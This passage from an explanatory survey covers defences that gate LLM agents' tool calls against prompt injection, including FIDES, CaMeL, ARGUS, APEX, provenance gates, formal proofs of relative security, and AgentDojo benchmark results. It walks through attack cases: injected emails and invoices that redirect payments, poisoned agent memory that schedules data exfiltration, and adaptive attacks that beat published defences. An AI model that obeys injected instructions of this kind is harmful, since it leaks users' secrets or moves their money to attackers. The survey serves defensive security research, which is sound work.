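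Biba's rule denies the genuine refund because it treats all strangers' emails alike. It allows the mistaken payout change because the model had read nothing untrusted, and it would allow a backdoored model's proposals for the same reason. Checking provenance therefore can't replace fixed rules on arguments, which deny the unlisted account whatever went wrong inside the model.

Another drawback is that the agent's level never rises by itself. After the agent reads one email from a stranger, it can't issue refunds for the rest of the session, even if the merchant asks for them directly. Restarting the agent with an empty context restores its level but loses its work. The alternative is endorsement, in which an authorized person vouches for the data through a trusted channel.

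### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design meant to keep the agent's level from falling. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read the data.

When the agent combines data, the result's labels for trust and permitted readers keep the restrictions from every source. Trusted text mixed with untrusted text becomes untrusted. If the merchant, the bookkeeper and the warehouse may read one document, and the merchant, the bookkeeper and a supplier may read another, only the merchant and bookkeeper may read a summary of both.

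A tool call goes through these steps:

1. A tool returns data with labels attached.
2. If adding the data would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model proposes its next call, using variable names as arguments where it needs to. The call takes the label of the context, and each variable keeps its own.
4. The gate compares these labels with the rule for that tool. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a trusted context. A call that sends data out requires every recipient to be on the data's list of readers.
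5. If the call passes, software replaces the variable names with the stored data and runs it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague. The model can do this without reading them, by passing the messaging tool the name of the variable that holds them. A strict rule would still reject the call because the emails are untrusted. FIDES can apply a different rule to each argument, requiring a trusted source for the recipient but accepting any source for the message.

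If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES uses a quarantined model for this. The model has no tools, and its output goes into another untrusted variable. A malicious email could still make the summary empty or false, but it couldn't add a recipient.

Other tasks require the main model to learn something from the mail, such as whether it contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept such an answer where it would reject free text, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. The merchant should use this exception carefully, because a fraudster needs only a yes if the question is "Does this customer want a refund?"

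The main model can also open a variable and read the text, but its context then becomes untrusted and later payments fail the check. This is a problem when the user asks it to follow instructions in a file. With no attack and no checks, a GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% of simulated banking tasks. It completed 37.5% with only labels and checks, and 52.5% when FIDES's variables were added.

Some of the completed tasks were also less reassuring than they looked. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines because outsiders could write them. The model looked only at the amounts, decided that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password. The gate correctly allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, but the model had ignored relevant evidence.

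### Raising a label

Since strict labels block so much, people need a way to override them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent on top of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse a piece of data. In their example, a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action. The user has to approve ten calls if the agent reads the email without asking for endorsement. If the user endorses the email first, FIDES relabels it as trusted and the agent does all ten jobs without asking again.

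Endorsing a whole document saves the user effort, but the approval also covers anything an attacker has added, such as an eleventh job slipped into the list. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, ties the confirmation to the exact value that a sensitive action will use. For example, a merchant would confirm one account number, not the email it came from. This is safer, but it brings back the repeated questions that endorsement was meant to avoid.

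### FIDES in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. One report contains text that leads the model to open a file of secrets and post the file's contents as a public comment.

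By default, the toolkit hides the report in a variable so that the main model never sees the malicious text. The developer in this example has let the model read the report directly, so the injection can influence it. The gate allows the agent to open the file, but the file's private label then applies to everything the agent does next. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the gate blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. If the injection had asked the agent to alter a file, the integrity label would have stopped it, because the file-writing tool rejects calls from an untrusted context.

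### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, has the model write its whole plan before any untrusted text arrives. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an email, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a variable.

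Each variable carries tags that record its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then returns allow or deny with a reason.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a channel's messages and tell him that a meeting is at three. The plan has three steps: read the messages, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the meeting time to that address. An injection in the channel can't add a fourth step because the privileged model never reads it. But it can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the policy also has to check the address's tags before the message goes out.

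The plan can contain branches and loops, but the privileged model has to write them before the messages are read. This works for "refund every order the warehouse has marked as damaged" but not for "do what my colleague asks in her email", because the steps depend on what the email says. FIDES is more flexible, since its model can read the email and then work under the restrictions that follow. Even so, CaMeL's losses on a standard benchmark were modest. Narisetty and colleagues cite 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% without the defence.

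A plan written in advance also lets software find some violations before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL traces which values in the plan will come from untrusted sources. If the plan would take a payment's recipient from an untrusted source and the policy forbids that, the extension rejects the plan and prompts the model for another. CaMeL alone would detect the violation only when it reached the payment, perhaps after many other steps had taken effect.

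### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

*APEX* (2026) observes that useful tasks often depend on untrusted information. Summarizing a web page, for example, requires using its content. A gate therefore has to check whether the user's task permits this particular use of the information, and can't reject it just because it is untrusted.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* made a similar distinction between filling in an authorized task and expanding it. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, apply the distinction to each part of a call. Trusted sources have to authorize the operation and its target, while outside content may supply other details. An invoice can therefore set the amount of a payment, but if the user said to pay account B, a line in the invoice naming account C cannot change the recipient. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* similarly requires each field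 of an action to identify the source of its authority. An agent can quote an untrusted email in a reply without letting the email's content determine who receives the reply.

The rule is harder to apply when the user names no target. A user who says "pay my latest electricity bill" expects the agent to find both the amount and the account in the bill. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill to which an attacker has added a demand for a second payment to another account. A list of permitted tools would allow the extra payment because it uses the tool the task needs. A label on the whole bill couldn't separate it from the real payment, since both account numbers come from the document the user told the agent to read.

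ARGUS therefore labels passages within a document. It keeps a graph of what the agent has read and done, with arrows showing which text led to which action. For the bill, it works as follows:

1. ARGUS takes limits from the user's request that later text can't change, such as the kind of task and its scope.
2. A language model divides the bill into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous. A passage that conflicts with the task, or makes a claim that nothing earlier supports, is anomalous.
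3. When the agent proposes a payment, another model call traces each argument back to the passages that support it. An argument with no support counts as anomalous.
4. If any argument rests on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same value.
5. ARGUS also checks the whole action against the limits from the first step. The payment runs only if it passes, and otherwise the agent gets a hint about what to verify.

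ARGUS leaves anomalous passages in the agent's context because deleting them made the agent perform worse. The passages do harm only if an action relies on them.

The weak point is that a language model assigns the labels. In Weng and colleagues' simulated tasks, attackers achieved their goals in 28.8% of cases without a defence and 3.8% with ARGUS. When the researchers treated every document as a single benign passage, the rate rose to 25.0%, so nearly all of the protection depends on that model's reading of the text. Attackers who knew the whole design raised the rate only to 5.9% overall, but they raised it from 2.5% to 15.0% for messages passed between agents. The tests used GPT-4o-mini both as the agent and inside ARGUS, and stronger models might do better or worse in either role.

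*APEX* avoids labeling passages, arguing that labels can be lost or diluted as a model reasons. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that specifies the permitted actions and how each argument may get its value. For a refund, the contract might say that the order number comes from the customer's email and the amount from the price on that order. When the agent proposes a refund, APEX recomputes the amount from the recorded tool results and rejects the call if the two differ.

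APEX also replaces certain details in untrusted text, such as an account number the task doesn't need, with random codes that act as decoys. If a code turns up as the recipient of a payment, it must have come from that text. If the stranger's account number were replaced this way, the gate could trace the proposal to its source without following the model's reasoning.

Both checks rely on a correct contract, which a model writes by interpreting the request. *APEX* also excludes cases where the user has authorized everything but the result is still harmful, such as a reply whose content an attacker controls. A refund for a broken lamp is a similar case. APEX can confirm the order and the price, but the only evidence of the damage is the customer's claim.

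### Agents that remember

When an agent runs all the time, an attacker's text has longer to affect what it does. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces an example through the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that keeps memories and can schedule jobs. An attacker emails a tip about a daily health check, with a web address to send the results to, and the agent saves a note. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and it schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address every day.

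The owner did ask for the job and is allowed to schedule jobs, so a gate that checks only who made the latest request has no basis for blocking it. OpenClaw marks outside text as untrusted and adds a warning for the model, but in a small test the model still proposed a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. The test didn't run the proposed jobs.

Maloyan and Namiot's gate attaches a tag to every item the agent stores, recording the channel, the person and the device it came from. A note made from several items inherits all their tags. When the agent proposes an action, the gate collects the tags of everything that has appeared in the model's context during the session, including retrieved notes. In simplified form, the rule is

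Allow(a) only if Sources(a) ⊆ Trusted, or the owner has approved exactly a

The health-check note still carries the attacker's tag, so the gate denies the job unless the owner approves it. The model can't remove the tag by rewording the note, because its output inherits the tags of everything it has read. As in Millstone and colleagues' design, an approval covers one exact action and arrives on a channel the model can't write to, but here it also works only once.

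Considering where a proposal came from probably leads to many approval requests. The gate counts every item in the context as an influence, so an agent that has opened one stranger's email will need approval for each consequential action in that session. Maloyan and Namiot haven't measured how many requests this adds. They tested the gate's code on 42 prepared cases but haven't tried it in a working agent or against an attacker who adapts to it.

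Memory also lets attackers tamper with the records of where things came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports an attack on recorded lineage, the chain of steps through which a memory arose. Its remedy ties a memory's authority to its original source and raises that authority only when at least two independent parties confirm the content. Restoring old copies can also undo a loss of trust. If the merchant withdraws trust from a note and the agent then restores a saved state from last week, the note may come back with its old label. *ClawMMU* (2026), which applies Biba's minimum to agent memory, makes such withdrawals survive a restore.

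### Who sent the request

Some gates use a narrower kind of provenance, the identity of the person the agent is working for. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the gate on a separate machine and gives every user a secret key, which the user's software uses to sign each message. The signature covers the user's identity, the session, the content, the time and a single-use number, so nobody can alter or resend the message. The gate checks the signature and records whose session it is. Each tool call must then cite the latest verified message, and the gate applies that user's permissions.

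Signatures stop people from gaining authority by claiming it. If a customer in a shared chat writes that the merchant has approved a payout change, the signature shows the message came from the customer. Kodathala tested the design on nine incidents from a study in which researchers tried to misuse agents in a shared environment. The gate blocked all nine, while a policy that checked arguments without verifying identity blocked four.

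A verified sender can still pass on hostile text. When the merchant signs "deal with the morning's mail", the agent reads the stranger's email with the merchant's authority. The same happens if the merchant pastes a supplier's altered invoice into the chat, because a signature shows who sent the words, not who wrote them. Kodathala acknowledges that identity alone doesn't constrain an injection acting under the current user's authority. Only the rules on that user's arguments and number of calls constrain it. So aiAuthZ protects against injections in the merchant's inbox about as well as a source-blind gate with the same rules.

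### When labels are wrong

Source-blind and provenance-aware gates both need a correct policy, but a provenance-aware gate also depends on source labels, which can be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in untrusted text. Most designs trust whatever the user enters, so the pasted text gets the user's authority.

Developers can also forget a label. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, data from an unlabeled tool counts as trusted and public, so a stranger's text that arrives through one can get the highest level of trust. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. Maloyan and Namiot's gate already treats anything without a recorded source as untrusted, so a forgotten label blocks legitimate work until someone notices.

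Even a careful developer may find that no single label fits a record. The merchant's order record contains a price the merchant set and a delivery note the customer typed. Labeling the whole record as trusted would let an injection in through the note, and labeling it as untrusted would stop the agent from relying on the price. Separate labels for each field solve this, but someone has to choose them for every tool and update them whenever the tool changes.

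Published tests tend to understate this problem. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. This is a sensible way to test the gate's logic, but it made the labels match the attacks perfectly, whereas a merchant has to guess which fields an attacker will use.

Another limit is that a gate can record the model's inputs and outputs but, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, can't observe how the model combined the texts in between. If the model has read the merchant's request and ten emails, the gate can't tell which of them produced the figure 150. Under Biba's rule, the gate treats all of them as sources, which is safe but blocks a lot. Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method of estimating which texts mattered and having the model answer again with only those. The new answer can carry a better label because the model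 produced it without seeing the rest.

Sometimes knowing a proposal's source wouldn't help. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. Its verdict has to depend on the paper under review, and that paper's author can add text that biases the verdict without giving any command. Even a perfect source label would mark every verdict as coming from an untrusted paper, so it wouldn't distinguish fair verdicts from manipulated ones.

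### Which actions need provenance

The operator can write source-blind rules in a few lines and test them on a list of calls, and the rules don't depend on a record of what the model read. They work best where the arguments alone show whether an action is acceptable. For example, if the proposed payout account for the merchant isn't on the verified list, the gate should deny the change whoever asked for it, and a source label would add little.

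Refunds are different, because a deserved refund and a fraudulent one can be identical calls. The source helps tell them apart, but it isn't enough on its own. The merchant could let the agent pay refunds of up to 200 dollars when the merchant asks for them directly. For refunds prompted by an email, the gate could check the amount against the order and send anything over 50 dollars to the merchant. The customer with the 40-dollar lamp would still get the money at once, while the stranger asking for 150 dollars would need the merchant's approval.

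In this arrangement, the labels can only tighten the fixed rules. If a label wrongly marks the stranger's email as the merchant's own request, the gate allows the 150-dollar refund, as would a gate that ignores sources, but its list still protects the payout account.

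## What can be proved about an agent behind a gate?

Unlike a test, which covers only the attacks somebody tried, a proof can cover every output a model might produce. But it holds only under stated assumptions, so its value depends on whether a real agent meets them. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu state one theorem about models that must tell commands from data on their own, and another about the Command Gate, which checks a model's proposals.

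### Models that learn to separate commands from data

The theorem about models applies when trusted instructions and untrusted content arrive in one stream of tokens, and only the content and the model's own computation determine which parts count as commands. An attacker can then write text that makes the model treat untrusted content as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". The same holds for a language-model filter if it reads the same stream.

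"Non-zero" is a weak conclusion. Models usually choose each token at random from a distribution that gives every token some chance, however small. A model that obeyed one injection in a trillion would satisfy the theorem, but the merchant would have little to fear from it. Bhattarai and Vu also only sketch the proof, asserting that attackers can always find text that crosses a learned boundary. They claim only that training alone can't give a guarantee, not that every agent will fall to an attack or that training never helps, so people still have to measure how often a particular model fails.

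Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a more exact version. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. Suppose an observer sees one vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ × (1 − TV)

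where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors are. It is 1 if they don't overlap and 0 if they are identical. With a TV of 0.98, the best possible guess is wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is certain for single words, because the model starts from the same vector for "refund" whoever wrote it. The model then mixes in information from the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the resulting vectors also overlap. The assumption is plausible given how often injections succeed, though it could be false for some future model. Their result doesn't apply when an external policy engine authorizes the tool calls, as an action gate does.

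*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) finds a similar limit for defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass through unchanged, the defence can't make every output safe. Safe prompts shade gradually into unsafe ones, so such a defence must also leave some borderline prompt unchanged. A gate can treat similar cases differently, for example by allowing a refund of 200 dollars and denying one of 200.01.

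### What the gate theorem assumes

Under the Command Gate theorem, no model output can run an action that the gate's decision function σ denies if σ is correct, contains no language model and checks every action.

Bhattarai and Vu give no proof, but a short one is enough. If every action must pass the check before it runs, and the check correctly passes only actions that σ allows, then no action that σ denies can run. The argument is sound, but its assumptions already contain almost all of the conclusion. The theorem holds for a σ that allows everything as well as for a strict one.

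Even so, the theorem lets a merchant concentrate on testing the policy code for faults and looking for routes around it, without having to predict what the model will do.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) extends the argument to a whole run by induction. The system starts in a state that satisfies safety rules written by people. Before each action, a solver checks whether the next state would also satisfy them, and the action runs only if it would. Every state the system reaches therefore satisfies the rules. This proof also assumes complete mediation, and it needs a reliable way to translate ordinary language into formal terms, which the paper describes as an open research problem.

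### Why noninterference is too strict

None of these results shows whether an allowed action can help an attacker, for example by carrying a secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) addresses such leaks. In its framework, as in CaMeL, a trusted planner fixes the steps of the task before the agent reads anything untrusted. A gate then checks every tool call and every untrusted read. The attacker writes the untrusted content and sees outgoing messages and web requests. To cover the worst case, Dongol also lets the attacker choose which texts the model obeys and when.

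A traditional standard for such a system is noninterference, which means that what an attacker observes must not depend on the user's secrets. Two runs that differ only in those secrets must look identical to the attacker.

Useful agents are meant to break this rule. Dongol's example is an assistant that tells anyone who emails a meeting request when the user is available. The user wants this disclosure, but noninterference forbids it. The user could write a list of permitted disclosures, but would need a new list for each task.

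Calling an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injection would also be too strict. If a stranger's injection gets the assistant to reveal the user's availability, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

Dongol therefore uses relative security, which compares the real agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan behind the same gate, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. The idea comes from research on processors that save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. In that research, a program counts as secure if running instructions early adds no leaks.

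More formally, two runs r₁ and r₂ of the real agent form a leak if

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

where Act is the content the attacker supplied and Obs is what the attacker observed. The attacker did the same thing twice and saw different results, so the difference reveals something about the secrets. For every such pair, relative security requires two runs of the reference agent that start from the same data, contain the same secrets and also form a leak.

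The attacker's content in the reference runs may differ from the content in the real ones. This lets a genuine meeting request match an injected one, but it also makes the definition too lenient in some cases. Suppose an agent tells strangers whether their guess at a secret four-digit code is right, and an injection makes it send the whole code. For any two codes, some guess sent to the reference agent would tell them apart, so the injected agent meets the definition, even though an honest reply reveals only whether one guess among 10,000 was correct. Dongol also defines a stricter version that fixes the attacker's content in the reference runs without regard to the secrets, and the injected agent fails it.

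### The email summarizer and the meeting reply

In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, though this task doesn't require it. An injection in the email leads the model to request a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the request. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the leak is new and Alice's agent is insecure.

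In the safe version, the gate withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model may still propose the request, but the gate denies it and the attacker observes nothing. Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence. It doesn't interfere with Alice's task, which never needed the tool. If the agent had to send a reply after reading the email, a fence around the sending tool would block the reply too.

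Another pair of examples separates intended disclosures from new ones. Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and an injection gets the agent to send it in response to an email that isn't a meeting request. The agent is still relatively secure, because a genuine request would have produced the same disclosure. If the agent also has access to a password reset code and an injection makes it send that code, the agent is insecure, because no genuine email would get the reference agent to reveal it.

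The model obeys the injection in both cases. The favourable result for the calendar covers only the injection that Dongol modelled. Giving the same agent one more secret can change that result, as the reset code did.

### When to withdraw a tool

A fence can stop an injection only if it is in place before the injection can take effect. In three further examples, the agent can send messages, and its plan includes a step that locks the sending tool.

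| Order of steps | What an injection can send before the lock | Relatively secure? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret | No |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory | No |
| Lock, read the email | Nothing | Yes |

The lock must come before the agent first reads untrusted content, because the model can obey an email as soon as it has read it. Locking just before the agent reads the secret can be too late, since the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

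Order also matters when the gate limits the number of calls. Suppose the gate allows one message per run. If the plan sends its message before the agent reads any email, the gate blocks any further message that an injection prompts. If the agent reads the email first, an injection can make it send the reset code in its one allowed message, and the gate then blocks the genuine reply.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

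An approval lets an agent use a tool after it has read untrusted content. In Dongol's example, the agent repeatedly reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply and sends the reply.

Suppose a user approves a reply, but her approval covers the sending tool and so allows one message with any content. Before the agent sends the reply, an injection can make it send her private data to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, so the gate blocks the reply she wanted to send.

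If Alice instead approves the exact message, the gate allows an injected message only when it is identical to her reply, so the attacker receives only what she approved.

Timing can still leak information about private data. If the data matches the approved reply, the injected message passes the gate and goes out one step early, so an attacker who can time each step learns that the two are equal. Approving exact calls is therefore secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, but not against one who also sees their timing.

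### The fence theorem

Dongol's fence theorem generalizes the safe summarizer. An agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- The gate revokes every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content.
- Nothing restores those tools later in the run.
- Each injection that the model obeys produces a single tool call.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

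The theorem also assumes that the attacker observes the content and order of messages but not their timing, and can't observe denied calls.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. An injection can't affect the agent until the agent has read it, and by then the gate has revoked the tools the injection could make it call. The gate denies the injected call, nothing changes, and the reference agent waits. At every other step, both agents do the same thing behind gates in the same state. Given the same secrets and attacker content, they therefore produce the same observations, which also satisfies the stricter definition. Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, verified the theorem and Dongol's verdicts on 25 example agents.

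Restoring a revoked tool can undo the protection. In one example, an agent works in a loop, and each new report from the user restores the sending tool. The previous email is still in the model's context, so an injection in it can make the agent send the new report to the attacker. Restoring the tool is safe only if a fresh session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content.

Dongol models a 2024 attack on ChatGPT in which a web page planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. Each new session restored the tool that loads images and then loaded the memory, which the gate didn't treat as untrusted. The stored instruction could therefore make the assistant use the tool to send out the user's messages. Treating the memory as another untrusted read blocks the attack.

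The single-call condition matters because an injection can do harm without making a call. Suppose the plan sends a stored text back to its author, and an injection replaces that text with a secret. The plan's own message then carries the secret, and the fence doesn't apply because the plan needs the sending tool. Discarding any changes an injection makes to stored data prevents this, provided the fence also covers any further reads the injection attempts.

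The fixed schedule may be the hardest condition for a real model to meet. It rules out a model that decides when to obey based on a secret or the gate's response. Real models read rejection messages and often act differently afterward.

The theorem mainly excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes along, which includes all agents that run the ordinary loop, such as the merchant's support agent. These agents have no plan fixed before they read untrusted content, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The framework also leaves out multi-agent systems and tools whose replies depend on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

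Relative security doesn't measure usefulness. A gate that denies every call satisfies it, because the reference agent runs behind the same gate and also does nothing. Dongol therefore notes that task completion needs a separate test.

Dongol's model of a 2025 attack on agents that use GitHub, a site for sharing code, shows the drawback of revoking tools. A user asked an agent to review the problems reported in a public project, and one report led the agent to publish private data in a proposed code change. Revoking the tool for proposing changes would stop the leak, but the user's task might have required that tool. Biba's rule has the same drawback.

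Some defences fail under these worst-case assumptions. One common method marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marks. Dongol proves that this method leaks however the software marks the text, unless the model follows that rule. Checking labels on data can also miss a leak. Suppose a quarantined model reads private notes and an email, and the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on its answer. Both messages are public constants, so they pass a label check, but an injection can make the choice between them reveal something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this leak, but Dongol hasn't modelled that mode.

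### Hijacking without a leak

An injection that makes an agent pay the attacker may reveal no secrets, so the hijacked agent can still satisfy relative security. Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) adds relative integrity, a test for such hijacking. It requires that everything the real agent does under attack be something the reference agent could do, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted content.

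Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If an injection adds a second payment to the attacker or makes the agent delete the email, the agent fails the test, because no invoice would make the reference agent do either. But if an injection changes the payee to the attacker, the agent passes, because the reference agent would also pay an invoice that named the attacker as payee. The weakness in that case is the user's plan, which is to pay whatever account the invoice states.

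Several defences stop leaks but not hijacking, or the reverse. The table gives Dongol's verdicts on small example agents.

| Defence | Prevents new leaks | Prevents new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Allowing only listed arguments | Yes | No |
| Approving the tool | No | No |
| Approving the exact call | Yes | Yes |
| Quarantined model without labels | No | Yes |

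Allowing only listed arguments doesn't prevent new actions, because an injection can still trigger a permitted call that the plan never makes. It prevents leaks only for the injections in the example. Approving the exact call passes the tests for both new actions and leaks, provided the model eventually stops obeying injections, because otherwise it would never continue with the plan.

An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe. In another example, a support desk releases order details if a model judges that the customer's email contains the right credential, such as a name and postcode. An injection makes the model accept anybody, so the attacker gets only what a real customer could get, but without knowing any credential. Dongol rejects this agent with a third test, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The agent fails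 because the injected email releases the details for two different credentials, which no single honest email would do.

Such inputs exist in practice. In Tensor Trust, a game in which players write prompts to guard an account, one 18-character input got past 43 of the defences. Dongol selected those 43 because they failed, so they don't show how common the weakness is. To fix it, the model should extract the credential from the email, and ordinary code should compare it with the record.

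The fence theorem extends to all three tests, with the same drawback. In a simulated banking task, a fence that revokes the payment tool stops an injected payment but also prevents the agent from paying a legitimate bill. A list of permitted payees allows the agent to pay the bill and stops payments to unlisted accounts, but an injection can still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

### A gate that follows the workflow

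A different kind of proof covers agents whose model chooses every call. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, design a gate that tracks what has already happened in a task. Their example is a software release agent that plans a change, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and then deploys the new version.

The gate represents the task as a Petri net, a diagram in which marks sit in places and actions move them. Each mark stands for a fact or a resource, such as a completed scan or an unused approval. An action can run only if the marks it needs are present, and running it removes some marks and adds others. A proposal has to pass four checks:

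1. The proposal matches a known action.
2. A separate validator accepts its arguments.
3. The net enables the action at this point in the task.
4. A supervisor, calculated in advance, permits the action.

If an injection leads the model to propose a deployment before anyone has approved one, the net contains no approval mark, so the gate rejects the proposal.

Approvals work like tickets. For a task that starts with none, the net keeps the count

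unused approvals = approvals given − deployments made

and this number can't fall below zero, so deployments can never outnumber approvals. By contrast, software that stores only "approved: yes" could accept the same approval repeatedly. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the approved version, which prevents the agent from using the approval to deploy another one.

The supervisor is needed because the gate can't refuse some events. Suppose a deployment finishes by itself once started, and an incident may freeze all releases in the meantime. Gu and Zhu calculate that no safe supervisor could then permit any deployment. The solution is to add a final publishing step that the gate can refuse during a freeze.

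They prove that if the supervisor is safe on the net, the running system stays safe whatever the model proposes. This requires four assumptions, and they describe how a system could fail without each one:

- The net's starting state matches reality. Otherwise, it might contain an approval that nobody gave.
- Each step in the net matches the real step. Otherwise, the gate might mistake a call that deletes the live database for one that deletes a test copy.
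- The list of forbidden states is complete. Otherwise, it might omit leaked passwords.
- Every action and outside event goes through the gate. Otherwise, the agent might deploy from a command line, or the gate might never learn of a freeze.

The guarantee covers which actions happen, in what order and how often, but not harmful arguments, leaks through permitted actions or a person's approval of something malicious. The validator has to judge the arguments, and Gu and Zhu don't analyse the validator. For example, their net could ensure that the merchant's agent pays one refund per approval, but not that the customer deserves the refund.

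Each refusal also takes extra compute, because the model has to run again to make another proposal. A gate that permits every safe action can cause far more refusals than a stricter one. Suppose an injection makes the agent request deployment with a probability of 90% at each attempt after the tests but before the scan. If the gate allows the tests and the scan in either order, these requests add about 4.4 expected refusals per release. If the gate requires the scan first, the agent never reaches the state that triggers the requests, and the increase is about 1.2.

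Gu and Zhu also simulated the release agent, using a script instead of a language model to make the proposals. The probability that an injection would make the script request immediate deployment ranged from 0 to 0.5, and they ran 10,000 episodes at each setting. The script also proposed a legitimate action two steps early with probability 0.15.

The gate allowed no unauthorized deployment at any setting, and every task finished. It refused the injected proposals and about 1.5 harmless but premature ones per episode. A simulated classifier, used for comparison, missed either 10% or 30% of injections. With the classifier, about 15% of episodes ended in an unauthorized deployment even when there were no injections, because the script sometimes requested deployment too early and the classifier checked only for attacks.

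The gate's count of zero unapproved deployments was certain in advance, because the net doesn't enable deployment without an approval. The completed tasks are weaker evidence about real agents, because the script always went on to the correct next step after a refusal. A language model might repeat the refused request or abandon the task.

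## How well do gates hold up in tests?

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Many published tests of gates use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent works in simulated accounts. Its four task suites cover banking, the chat service Slack, travel booking, and a workspace with email, calendar and files. The agent runs its normal loop, and its tool calls change the simulated data. For example, a payment moves money between simulated bank accounts.

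Each suite pairs tasks a user might request with goals an attacker might have. The banking suite's 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals make 144 test cases. In each case, the benchmark plants an injection in something the agent reads during the user's task, such as a bill. Narisetty and colleagues count 97 user tasks and 629 cases across all suites.

After a run, code checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, counting only executed actions, not proposals. Researchers also report the share of user tasks the agent completed, sometimes with injections present and sometimes without.

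The standard injection is a fixed, handwritten text, the same for every agent and every defence.

### The developers' own results

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many user tasks as before. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and to write and update Progent's rules. Their software automatically approved every update that expanded the agent's permissions. Denying all of these expansions let slightly fewer attacks through, because some of the extra permissions also covered the attacker's action. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

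On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the remaining cases, the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped all of these attacks, but that is much easier for someone who already knows which tools to trust.

In tests under attack, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on protecting multi-agent systems, also calls the drop in completed tasks comparatively modest.

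### Why fixed attacks mislead

A low success rate for a fixed attack shows only that a defence resists that attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden content from a model. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using as much computing power as they needed, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

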